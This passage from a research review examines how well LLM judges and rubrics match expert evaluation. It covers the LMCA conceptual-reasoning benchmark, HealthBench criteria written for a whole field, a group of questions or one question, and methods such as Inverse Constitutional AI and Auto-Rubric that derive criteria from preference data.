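Three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about the critique on freedom, and another was about how to interpret a text. The third was about a critique that opposes a proposal to integrate neighborhoods by force because people have a right to choose where they live. The raters disagreed about how far anyone making such a proposal would already have considered that right, and their overall ratings of this critique ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

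### Model scores and the ceiling

The main test of a judge on LMCA is whether it ranks critiques of the same position as the experts do. If $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the experts' overall ratings of two critiques, and $r_i$ is higher, the judge's error on the pair is

$$
\text{error} =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if the judge rates } i \text{ higher} \\
\tfrac{1}{2}(r_i - r_j) & \text{if it rates them equally} \\
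r_i - r_j & \text{if it rates } j \text{ higher}
\end{cases}
$$

The weighted pairwise ranking error averages this penalty over the pairs for each position and then over positions. Reversing two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a penalty of only 0.02, while reversing the two about Aunt Dahlia would give 0.96. In the first set of results, random ratings had an error of 0.173 and GPT-5 had 0.080.

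Extra reasoning before the verdict made little difference to those 2025 models. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that companies train reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't transfer to conceptual questions.

Newer LMCA results use a different scale. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

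LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic published in August 2026. Another 20% comes from a test of whether a model's answers are logically consistent, for example whether it ever rates "A and B" as more probable than A alone. The last 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about situations where someone can predict a model's behavior or where the model deals with copies of itself. An ideal model would score about 100 on both the consistency test and the decision theory questions, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91.

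On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach LMCA's ceiling in about a year. Models had almost reached it on decision theory, where Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the questions right.

### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a judge, the open model Qwen 3.6-27B, with the LMCA ratings. Most of the expert ratings had no written explanation, and writing explanations would have taken the experts much more time. The researchers therefore trained the judge to give a rating immediately, as a single digit from 0 to 9.

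The model assigns a probability $p_k$ to each digit $k$, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by these probabilities. Training uses a target distribution $q_k$, a bell curve centered on the expert's rating:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p_k \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \log p_k$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the judge's rating and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training penalty. The bell curve penalizes a small error much less than a large one, which makes sense because the experts' ratings are uncertain. It also stops the model from predicting a middle rating by putting half its probability on the lowest digit and half on the highest.

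In a small preliminary test, reasoning before answering reduced Qwen's ranking error only slightly, from 0.108 to 0.100. It reduced Claude Opus 4.8's error more, from 0.065 to 0.050.

The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five ways. After three passes through the training data, the judge had improved on all five test sets. It had closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tried longer training on one of the five splits:

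| Test set | Before training | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

Twelve passes cut the error roughly in half, even though that run used 262 critiques instead of 343. One expert spending 5 to 15 minutes on each critique would need about 22 to 66 hours to rate all 262.

Most of the improvement came from recognizing bad critiques. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, and the untrained judge gave 29% of them at least 0.9. It also gave at least 0.9 to 10% of the 42 human-written critiques that the expert had rated that low. After training, it gave no critique in either group such a high score. The untrained judge may have overrated fluent, confident writing. LMCA also includes some critiques chosen because AI judges had overrated them, which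 could explain part of the difference.

The trained judge kept its improvement when the critiques were rewritten, which rules out the simplest explanation, that it had memorized wording. Rewriting should also have reduced its advantage if it had merely learned to distrust the style of language models. But paraphrasing had hardly changed the judge's ratings even before training, and a paraphrase leaves many superficial features in place. For example, a vague critique usually stays vague. The translations gave weaker results at first, and after three training passes the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits. The large improvement after twelve passes suggests that the researchers had stopped too early, though they checked this on only one split.

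### New critiques, new positions and new topics

The test critiques were new to the judge, but the researchers don't report keeping whole topics out of training. They also don't say whether the five main splits kept positions separate. They mention holding out positions only for the twelve-pass run's validation set, which is separate from the test set. Calculating the ranking error requires at least two critiques of the same position. That would be a reason to keep each position's critiques together, but it doesn't show that the researchers did so.

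The difference could be large. Suppose the objection to Aunt Dahlia's second premise is in the training set, rated near 1, and the objection to the first premise is in the test set. The judge has already learned where the argument goes wrong, so it can rate the other objection low even if it has learned little about "is" and "ought". Holding out the whole position would prevent this, and the training set could still contain many other positions on ethics.

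The experiment therefore shows that the ratings transfer to new critiques, and perhaps to new positions. It is unknown how well they transfer to a new topic. The judge's new ability to reject fluent but empty critiques would probably carry over, since a critique with no specific point is weak on any subject. But choosing between two serious objections in decision theory may depend much more on knowing decision theory.

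A direct test wouldn't need new ratings, because the researchers have already tagged many items by topic. They could train one judge on critiques that exclude decision theory and another on the same number of critiques that include it. They could then compare both with the untrained judge on held-out positions in decision theory. If they reported pairs with an obviously bad critique separately from pairs of serious ones, the results would show which of the two abilities had transferred.

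The existing experiment offers a rough comparison between a general instruction and verdicts on single cases. The judge's prompt defined overall ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1 for critiques on any topic. With only that instruction, before training, the judge's error on the split in the table was 0.1106. Training on 262 rated critiques reduced it to 0.0532. The prompt left out most of the rubric, including the definitions of centrality and strength and their worked examples, so fuller written criteria might have produced some of the same improvement.

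## Rubrics written for a whole field, a group of questions or one question

OpenAI's health benchmark, HealthBench, has physicians' criteria at more than one level of abstraction for the same conversations, so researchers can compare levels while keeping the subject matter the same.

### How HealthBench organizes its criteria

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that a model must answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, and the median conversation has 11. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults. A judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the score is

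$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}$$

with anything below 0 counted as 0.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, used HealthBench to test their company's medical assistant. In one conversation, a clinician says that a patient with hemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. A response gets 10 points for telling the clinician within two sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 for not directing the clinician to emergency help. The company's assistant recommended fluids but didn't specify a dose of clotting factor or tell the clinician to call for help. It earned 7 points, lost 10, and scored 0 out of a possible 25.

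Most HealthBench criteria are each written for one conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many. One of them requires a referral to emergency care to appear early and clearly. Each of 3,671 conversations has at least one consensus criterion. HealthBench also sorts conversations into seven themes, such as emergency referrals and global health, and sorts criteria into five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. The axes are categories, but a researcher can turn them into five very broad criteria. HealthBench therefore has material for a whole field, for a topic such as emergency care, and for a single case, but no separate set of criteria for a subtopic such as chest pain.

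Physicians often disagree about whether a response meets a shared criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Differences between criteria explained only about 4 to 7% of the variation in disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the user's message was ambiguous or left out relevant information. Rewording the shared criteria would therefore probably help less than supplying the missing facts. The analysis didn't cover criteria written for one conversation, so it can't show whether physicians agree more about those.

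### One chest-pain answer at each level

Suppose an assistant tells the 54-year-old man with chest tightness and sweating to go to the nearest emergency department immediately, because this could be his heart even though it feels like indigestion. This is good advice, but it doesn't tell him to call an ambulance.

A judge using the five axes could reasonably find the answer accurate, complete, clear, suited to him and responsive to his message, and give it one point for each, or 5 out of 5. Two of the shared criteria that Ravichandran and colleagues describe reward referring the user to emergency care early and clearly, and not asking for unnecessary information. The answer does both, so it also gets full marks on these criteria.

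Suppose a doctor writes criteria for this message alone. She gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 7 for telling him not to drive himself, and 5 for explaining that heart trouble can feel like indigestion. She subtracts 8 for suggesting that he wait and see. The answer earns 5 of the 22 available points. The table compares it with two other answers.

| Answer | Five axes | Shared emergency criteria | Criteria for this message |
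|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance, don't drive, heart trouble can feel like indigestion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Go to the emergency department, heart trouble can feel like indigestion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Take an antacid and see a doctor tomorrow if it continues | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A judge can identify the dangerous answer with any of the three rubrics, but only the doctor's own criteria separate the other two. A strict judge using the five axes could have marked the second answer as incomplete only if they already knew that the ambulance mattered. A judge using the doctor's criteria doesn't need to know this beforehand, because the rubric includes it.

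A criterion about the subtopic, such as "Anyone with chest tightness and sweating is told to call an ambulance", would also have distinguished the first two answers, and it would apply to the next such message without more work from the doctor.

### Judges with broad, shared and specific criteria

Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compared the levels directly on a subset of HealthBench. Qwen judges of several sizes had to score a good answer above a bad one under four conditions: with no rubric, with five axis-level criteria, with 37 criteria shared across groups of questions, and with the criteria for that question. The judge gave a single score when it had no rubric; otherwise, it considered one criterion at a time and the points were added up.

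The question-specific criteria were consistently the most accurate. The shared criteria were also more accurate than no rubric, though Dhole doesn't report that the five axes were. Judges often decided that both answers met the coarser criteria, which produced many ties.

Such ties are likely whenever most answers meet a criterion. In Borgohain and Mariathas's data, physicians judged that responses met the shared criteria 77% of the time. If two answers each had an independent 77% chance of meeting a criterion, they would get the same result about 65% of the time. A rubric with only a few such criteria has few chances to separate the two answers.

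The size of the advantage also depends on how the test counts ties. A later reconstruction of the test counts a tie as a failure. If a broad rubric picked the better answer in 50% of pairs, picked the worse one in 10% and tied on the rest, its accuracy would be 50% under this rule, but 70% if ties earned half a point, as they do in the usual measure of pairwise accuracy. Broad criteria may therefore fail to separate two answers more often than they favor the worse one.

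Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, use this idea to improve rubrics that language models write. They collect eight sample answers to a question, and whenever more than two answers meet a criterion, a model splits that criterion into narrower ones. The method then discards near-duplicate criteria and those that favor a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

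More criteria don't help much if they all measure the same thing. If $m$ criteria are equally useful, equally noisy and equally weighted, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, Shen and colleagues' analysis implies that they are worth

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent criteria. Twenty criteria with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth only about 1.9 independent ones.

| Rubric for a GPT-4o judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
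|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% |
| Split and filtered, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% |

The comparison is still useful even though GPT-4o is an old model. A rubric for one question made the judge worse when the rubric's author had seen only the question, and letting the author see real answers brought the biggest improvement. Splitting and filtering the criteria added only about 3 points on this test. Doctors may also write better criteria after reading a few of the answers the criteria must distinguish.

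### Problems with the bad answers

The good answers in Dhole's comparison came from physicians. A Qwen model wrote the bad ones by answering the same question while following rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions. Its answer to the man with chest tightness might explain a vaccination schedule or ask about a child's fever. Such an answer would easily fail criteria about ambulances but might still meet criteria about clarity. The test may therefore overstate how much better question-specific criteria work than broad ones, at least when both answers address the question.

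The physicians' answers weren't always better either. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a sample of HealthBench questions and found that the physician's answer scored higher on the expert rubrics only about 60% of the time. They also measured how much an irrelevant rubric harmed the answers of eight models. The models lost between 9% and 37% of the expert criteria that their ordinary answers had met, and stronger models usually lost less. The model that had written Dhole's bad answers lost 27%, so many of those answers were probably decent. In Dhole's own results, the physicians' answers averaged only 0.37 on the physicians' rubrics.

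*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used bad answers that were closer to the good ones. OpenAI's o3 model rewrote 3,027 physician-approved answers to make them worse, for example by removing a warning or making specific advice vague, and people checked that each rewrite was worse. Judge models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters identified the better answer more often when they had a question-specific rubric, and the smallest judges gained the most. However, language models had written these rubrics with the help of reference answers, which may well have been the same answers the judges were supposed to prefer. Rubrics written without references helped less. The test also left out broad rubrics, so it supports using a specific rubric over using none but doesn't show how broad rubrics compare with either.

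In a fairer comparison, physicians would choose between two answers from current assistants without seeing any rubric. Researchers could then check how often rubrics at each level predict the physicians' choices.

### Using rubrics from similar questions

Dhole also tested whether expert rubrics for old questions could help with a new one. For each of 300 held-out HealthBench questions, a search tool found 20 similar questions in the training set. Qwen3-14B then read those questions and their physician-written rubrics and wrote a rubric for the new question.

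To evaluate these rubrics, a judge scored physicians' answers with them and then with the physicians' own rubrics. The table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which would be 1 if both put the answers in the same order.

| How the model wrote the rubric | Correlation with expert scores | Average score of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.426 | −0.04 |
| 20 random questions with their rubrics | 0.466 | 0.40 |
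| 20 similar questions with their rubrics | 0.495 | 0.37 |
| 20 similar questions, without reasoning first | 0.545 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned on the training rubrics, without reasoning first | 0.457 | 0.29 |
| Physicians' own rubrics | 1.000 | 0.37 |

The best correlation is 0.079 higher than with random examples, but the model seems to have reasoned before writing only in the random-example condition. When it reasoned in both conditions, similar questions improved the correlation by just 0.029. This is the better estimate of the effect of question similarity, and with 300 questions it could easily be noise.

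Some of the larger improvement over having no examples probably came from the model learning how the points work. In one case, a woman in labor at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. Without examples, the model wrote a criterion that subtracts 4 points from a response that doesn't downplay the urgency, so a good answer would lose points. Errors like this would help explain why the average score without examples was below zero.

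In the same case, with rubrics from similar questions, the model gave more weight to urgent transfer and asked for practical preparations for transport. It still left out the physicians' advice to raise the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first and to massage the uterus if there is heavy bleeding after the birth. Expert criteria from similar questions seem to have helped more with the general handling of an emergency than with medical details that only this question needed.

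The test questions were a random sample from the same collection, so this is evidence of transfer to new cases but not to new subtopics.

### Fixed and specific rubrics in training

A rubric can also supply the reward when a model is trained, and then even criteria that apply to only one question can improve the model's answers to others. For example, a model repeatedly rewarded for giving the right dose may become more careful about doses in general.

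Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 20,000 medical questions and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. In one condition, every training question had the same rubric, which required the answer to be correct, complete, concise and useful. In others, OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o wrote a separate rubric for each question from a reference answer. A judge either marked each criterion separately, with a formula adding up the results, or gave one overall rating based on the whole rubric.

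| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 8.2% |
| Overall rating without a rubric | 24.9% |
| Four fixed criteria, added up | 24.7% |
| Question-specific criteria, added up | 25.6–29.8% |
| Question-specific criteria, one overall rating | 31.1–31.9% |
| Overall rating by comparison with the reference answer | 31.6% |

The fixed rubric did no better than having no rubric. The best result was 7.2 points higher, but the judge also combined the criteria differently in that condition. When the judge added up the criteria in both conditions, question-specific criteria did better than the fixed rubric by 0.9 to 5.1 points, depending on which model wrote them. In a separate experiment that trained on HealthBench questions, the fixed rubric reached 29.0% and question-specific rubrics reached 37.2%.

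Some of this advantage came from the information in the rubrics rather than their specificity. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient over four hours, the rubric includes the recommended amount. The fixed criterion only requires a correct answer, so the judge has to know or work out the amount. Comparing answers directly with the reference worked about as well as the best rubrics. Training on question-specific rubrics that models wrote for HealthBench without seeing references gave scores of 31.1% to 34.2%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics that o3-mini wrote with references. The reference-free scores were still above the fixed rubric's 29.0%, although the training sets differed slightly.

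The size of the judge had a less consistent effect. Question-specific rubrics raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 25.4% to 26.2% with a 32-billion-parameter judge.

In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a very different task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to review scientific papers by identifying weaknesses and suggesting revisions. They first trained it on examples based on real reviews and authors' replies, then used reinforcement learning with one of three rewards: a fixed rubric for the task, a judge's direct rating, or a rubric for the individual weakness in a given paper. GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics for individual weaknesses after seeing good reference reviews and a range of the model's own attempts, so the rubrics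 could target mistakes the model was making.

| Training | Identifying weaknesses | Suggesting revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Fixed rubric | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Direct rating by the judge | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Specific rubric | 69.3 | 73.4 |

The fixed rubric hardly changed the overall scores, and it did worse than letting the judge give its own rating. A fixed list may have kept the judge from considering problems it would otherwise have noticed. But the specific rubrics drew on reference reviews and sample attempts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specificity either. GPT-5.4 also helped produce the training examples, wrote the rubrics, applied many of the criteria and gave the scores in the table. Human reviewers supported the finished system's advantage over other review models, but they didn't compare the rewards.

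Both studies used test items that were not in the training data, so their specific criteria transferred in the sense that rewarding good answers to some questions improved answers to others. But language models wrote these rubrics, and neither study tested whether the same number of expert hours would improve answers more if spent on specific rubrics or on general ones.

### Generated rubrics that resemble experts' rubrics

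If a language model could write rubrics as good as a doctor's, the doctor wouldn't have to write a new one for each question. *GenRubric* (2026) trained models to write rubrics without additional human labels. After training, scores from the models' rubrics agreed more closely with scores from expert rubrics, including in domains left out of training.

Agreement is an incomplete test, however, because a generated rubric might rank existing answers much as the experts do and still be a poor guide to improving them. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives an example in which the rubric with the better-looking text led to a worse response.

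Skalnes and colleagues tested this by changing the answers. They took 105 HealthBench questions and had Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each write rubrics for them. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the questions, then made the smallest edits needed for its answers to meet every generated criterion. The researchers measured the effect on the physicians' criteria:

$$Q = \frac{\text{expert criteria met after the edit} - \text{expert criteria met before}}{\text{expert criteria not met before}}$$

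Suppose an answer misses eight expert criteria. If an edit makes it meet two of them but fail one it had met before, the net improvement is one out of eight, or 12.5%.

The result was 11% for Opus's rubrics, and neither of the other models produced a gain clearly above zero. All three had looked moderately good on standard measures of resemblance to the expert rubrics, scoring between 0.3 and 0.75 on scales where 1 is best. The score on one of those measures fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 under a stricter definition of when two criteria match.

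The generated rubrics were much better at detecting damage than improvement. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to fail the generated criteria, the edited answers also failed 55 to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously met. When it edited them to fail the expert criteria, they also failed 40 to 65% of the generated criteria they had previously met. A hospital could therefore use a generated rubric to notice that an assistant has become worse, but would have little reason to think that a higher score means it has become better.

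This asymmetry is partly due to the size of the edits. Making an answer fail every generated criterion took an average of 339 words of insertions and deletions and left it at 42% of its original length, while making it pass them all took 78 words. Removing more than half of an answer will probably harm it by almost any standard. But the asymmetry also appeared when each edit targeted a single criterion. Making an answer meet a generated criterion it had failed left its result on the expert rubric unchanged 82 to 87% of the time, compared with 47 to 57% for making it fail one it had met.

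The small improvements seem to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' results, where training on generated rubrics raised scores on expert criteria substantially. The most likely explanation is that their small model scored 8.2% before training, so it was missing many basic things that almost any sensible rubric would include. GPT-5.6 Terra already did most of those things, and its remaining omissions were more often things that the physicians had thought of and the rubric-writing models had not. Training a model on thousands of rubrics could also teach it habits that editing individual answers doesn't reveal.

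### Specificity and reuse

The evidence that specific rubrics work better is mostly about the questions they were written for. They may not be the best use of an expert's time, because each new question needs new criteria. At HealthBench's average of 9.7 criteria per conversation, another 1,000 conversations would need about 9,700 more. The Chinese benchmark in *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases, or 75,000 in total. HealthBench also has 34 shared criteria, which a judge can apply to a new conversation without anyone writing more, as long as the judge can tell which ones are relevant.

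Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, tried to make specific rubrics reusable while keeping some of their detail. They took physicians' criteria for HealthBench's health data tasks, such as summarizing notes and interpreting test results, and grouped similar ones using a language model's representations. Experts then corrected the groups and reduced them to 29 general criteria. For example, a criterion about preserving a patient's details and one about not inventing laboratory results both became part of a criterion about staying faithful to the evidence. For each new message, a judge selects the relevant criteria, and its selections matched human ones 83% of the time.

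When Yang and colleagues used these criteria as a training reward, the models were competitive with models trained on physicians' criteria for each conversation. The researchers scored both kinds of model with physicians' case-specific rubrics rather than with the general criteria. Applying all 29 criteria to every message, instead of selecting from them, made the training signal worse. These results suggest that a rubric can be useful without being written for each question, and that the fixed rubrics in the other training studies failed because they were too vague or because they applied the same list to every question.

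General criteria save expert time only after they have been developed. Researchers can infer such criteria from preference pairs, but Yang and colleagues started from roughly 5,000 assignments of detailed criteria to groups. Physicians had already written those detailed criteria one conversation at a time.

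## Deriving general criteria from individual judgments

A doctor can choose between two answers much faster than she can write criteria for them. If a language model could work out the reason for her choice and state it in general terms, her choice on one message would provide a criterion for others. But her choice between the two chest-pain answers also fits reasons she didn't intend, such as "mentions a hospital" and "is longer". A reward model mixes all of these reasons in its weights, where nobody can read them. If a language model writes them down as criteria, the doctor can at least cross out the wrong ones.

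### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, people write principles and a language model judges responses by them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) started instead with preferences and looked for a short list of principles that would let a language model reconstruct them.

The method first gives a model each pair of responses and the label showing which one was preferred, and the model generates several principles that could explain the choice. The method then groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. Next, the model applies each remaining principle to every training pair and records which response it favors, or that it isn't relevant. The method drops principles that don't help reconstruct the labels or that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of labels they predict correctly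 minus the number they predict incorrectly, and keeps the top few.

Testing each principle on all the pairs could show that "is longer" is a poor principle, since it would fail on the headache pair. But the method favors broad principles by design. If chest pain made up 3% of the doctors' cases, the 10% rule would also remove "anyone with chest tightness and sweating is told to call an ambulance", however reliable it was.

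Findeis and colleagues derived principles from 65 human-labelled pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o did about as well with the principles as without them, because it already agreed with people most of the time. The researchers then reversed every label, so that the worse response counted as the winner. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels on its own, and with 66% when given principles derived from reversed labels. So a short list of principles can transfer information from labels to new cases when the judge doesn't already share the preferences. Reversal is an unusually simple change, though, since one idea such as "prefer the less helpful answer" explains much of it. Agreement was no higher in a larger experiment with 324 training pairs, at 61%.

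Principles that predict the labels may not be the annotators' reasons, and several different lists of principles may predict the labels equally well. Some of the lists for the original labels included a preference for verbose or redundant responses, which the annotators probably didn't have in mind.

### From one preference to a core set

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate method called Auto-Rubric, which works on one preference pair at a time. A language model, Qwen3-32B, compares the two responses and proposes criteria that would explain the label. It then judges the pair using only those criteria. If it picks the wrong response, it gets feedback on the mistake and revises the criteria, up to ten times.

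On human labels from HelpSteer3, the criteria agreed with the label for 86% of pairs at the first attempt and 96% after revision. These figures measure only how well the criteria fit the pairs they were derived from. For example, the criterion "mentions a hospital" would pass the check on the chest-pain pair at the first attempt.

The criteria go into a pool, which soon fills with near-duplicates. To choose a varied core set, the method turns each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. It then looks for the set with the highest coding rate:

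$$C(R) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\,E_R^{\top}E_R\right)$$

Here $R$ is a set of $|R|$ criteria, the columns of $E_R$ are their embeddings, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The coding rate measures the volume that the embeddings span, which is large if they point in many different directions and small if they point the same way.

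Suppose every embedding has length 1. A single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a second raises the rate to 1.10 if the two are unrelated, to 1.04 if their similarity is 0.5, and not at all if they are identical. If the set already has two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of either lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07, because the formula divides by the number of criteria.

The method processes the pairs in batches of ten. After each batch, it rebuilds the core set by repeatedly adding whichever criterion increases the coding rate most. The gain turned negative at the sixth batch, and the process stopped after the seventh, when it had used 70 pairs and the set contained about 60 criteria.

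Finally, a language model arranges the criteria under five headings, each with several concrete checks. The checks under factual accuracy, for example, include verifying names, numbers and dates, and stating assumptions when information is missing. Judges use the same rubric for every prompt.

Xie and colleagues claim too much when they interpret the early stop as evidence that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences. The coding rate doesn't take the labels into account, so it can't show that accuracy would have stopped improving with more labels. Gains in the coding rate would also eventually shrink for criteria from any source, because embeddings have a limited number of dimensions.

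### Coverage and precision

To see what each part of the rubric contributed, Xie and colleagues had a judge apply one heading at a time to held-out pairs. A criterion's coverage is how often it decides anything, and its precision is how often those decisions are right:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{pairs where the criterion picks a winner}}{\text{all test pairs}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{pairs where it picks the human winner}}{\text{pairs where it picks a winner}}$$

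| Heading | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 97.9% | 65.1% | 7.1 points |
| Comprehensive and coherent content | 97.2% | 65.9% | 4.8 points |
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 91.9% | 62.8% | 4.4 points |
| Compliance with requirements | 85.9% | 59.2% | 3.7 points |
| Fidelity to story and context | 71.9% | 68.2% | 3.7 points |

The heading with the lowest coverage has the highest precision, as expected if narrow criteria decide fewer cases but more accurately. Among the other four, however, lower coverage mostly goes with lower precision. If a tie counts as half a point, clarity alone would score about 65% and fidelity to context about 63%, so the higher precision of fidelity to context doesn't quite make up for its ties.

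Findeis and colleagues' results are also mixed. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, a principle favoring overly long responses was relevant to 97% of pairs and right in 57% of those. One favoring numbered lists was relevant to 46% and right in 62% of those. But one favoring vague, general responses was relevant to only 10% and right in 27% of those, so a principle that applies to few pairs can still be wrong in most of them.

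All of these criteria, even those with low coverage, apply across topics. Neither study tested a criterion as narrow as one about chest tightness and sweating, so the trade-off between breadth and accuracy is plausible but poorly measured.

### Seventy pairs and 26 million

Xie and colleagues tested their rubric on the benchmarks RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% without a rubric and 80.9% with one. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model built on the same base model and trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data and conclude that "alignment signals are highly compressible".

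The averages over all four benchmarks suggest a different conclusion:

| Evaluator | Preference pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 0 | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with Auto-Rubric | 70 | 84.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rubric | 0 | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with Auto-Rubric | 70 | 61.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 8B | 40 million | 90.9% |

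Qwen3-8B, the judge, nearly matched the reward model before it was given any labels. The 70 pairs added a useful 2.8 points, but they did not replace 26 million pairs. The judge also took a majority vote of five or ten answers on three of the benchmarks, both with and without the rubric, while a reward model gives one score.

Llama 3.1 8B is a better test because it was a much weaker judge to begin with. The rubric raised its average score by 2.4 points, while a reward model built on Llama scored 31 points higher than the untrained judge. That reward model also beat every judge that used the rubric, including Claude Sonnet 4 at 88.9%. Llama's low score may partly reflect difficulty following the judging instructions. Even so, the reward model learned a great deal from millions of labels that was missing from a page or two of criteria.

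The 70 labels also could have contributed at most 70 bits of information, because each one records only which of two responses is better. The rest of the rubric's content came from the responses and from Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size of the judge in the main comparison. Some of the smaller judge's improvement could therefore have come from the larger model rather than from the labels.

### What the labels added

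The study's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, help to separate these influences. The judge here is Qwen3-32B.

| Rubric | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 85.7% |
| Criteria from a single attempt | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| Criteria revised without checking | 82.0% | 85.8% |
| Checked criteria, random selection | 79.1% | 86.8% |
| Checked criteria, coding-rate selection, no headings | 81.1% | 87.4% |
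| Full method | 82.3% | 88.1% |
| Hand-written prompt from Arena-Hard | 83.2% | 87.1% |

Randomly selected criteria gave about half of the full improvement on both RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Checking criteria against the labels made almost no difference on RewardBench 2 but accounted for nearly all the improvement on RM-Bench. A general judging prompt that people had written for another benchmark, without any preference pairs, did slightly better than the full method on RewardBench 2. It was less reliable elsewhere and averaged 82.9% over the four benchmarks, compared with 86.3% for the full method.

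The choice of pairs hardly mattered either. Scores varied by less than half a point across rubrics from five different samples of HelpSteer3, and for Qwen3-8B, rubrics from GPT-4's labels did about as well as rubrics from human labels. The labels may all reflect the same few principles, or the model may write much the same rubric whatever labels it is given. Researchers could test the second explanation by giving the model the same 70 pairs with the winners hidden or chosen at random. If the resulting rubric worked just as well, the labels would have contributed nothing.

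*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test by comparing ways of deriving criteria on four preference datasets, with three judges. Five earlier methods averaged between 67.5% and 68.7% on held-out pairs, although they produced very different criteria. Inverse Constitutional AI averaged about three criteria, and on one dataset 63% of them applied to a typical prompt. Auto-Rubric had 20, of which only 3% applied. Another of the five, AgentEval, scored 68.2%, although it writes criteria from a description of the task without using any preferences. For the smallest judge, a rubric that Roy and colleagues had improved was worse than no rubric.

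That 3% is compatible with the high coverage in Xie and colleagues' table because the two figures measure different things. Roy and colleagues checked whether each criterion applied to a prompt, while Xie and colleagues checked whether a judge using a whole heading picked a winner. A judge can pick a winner even when the heading barely applies, presumably by relying on its own view instead.

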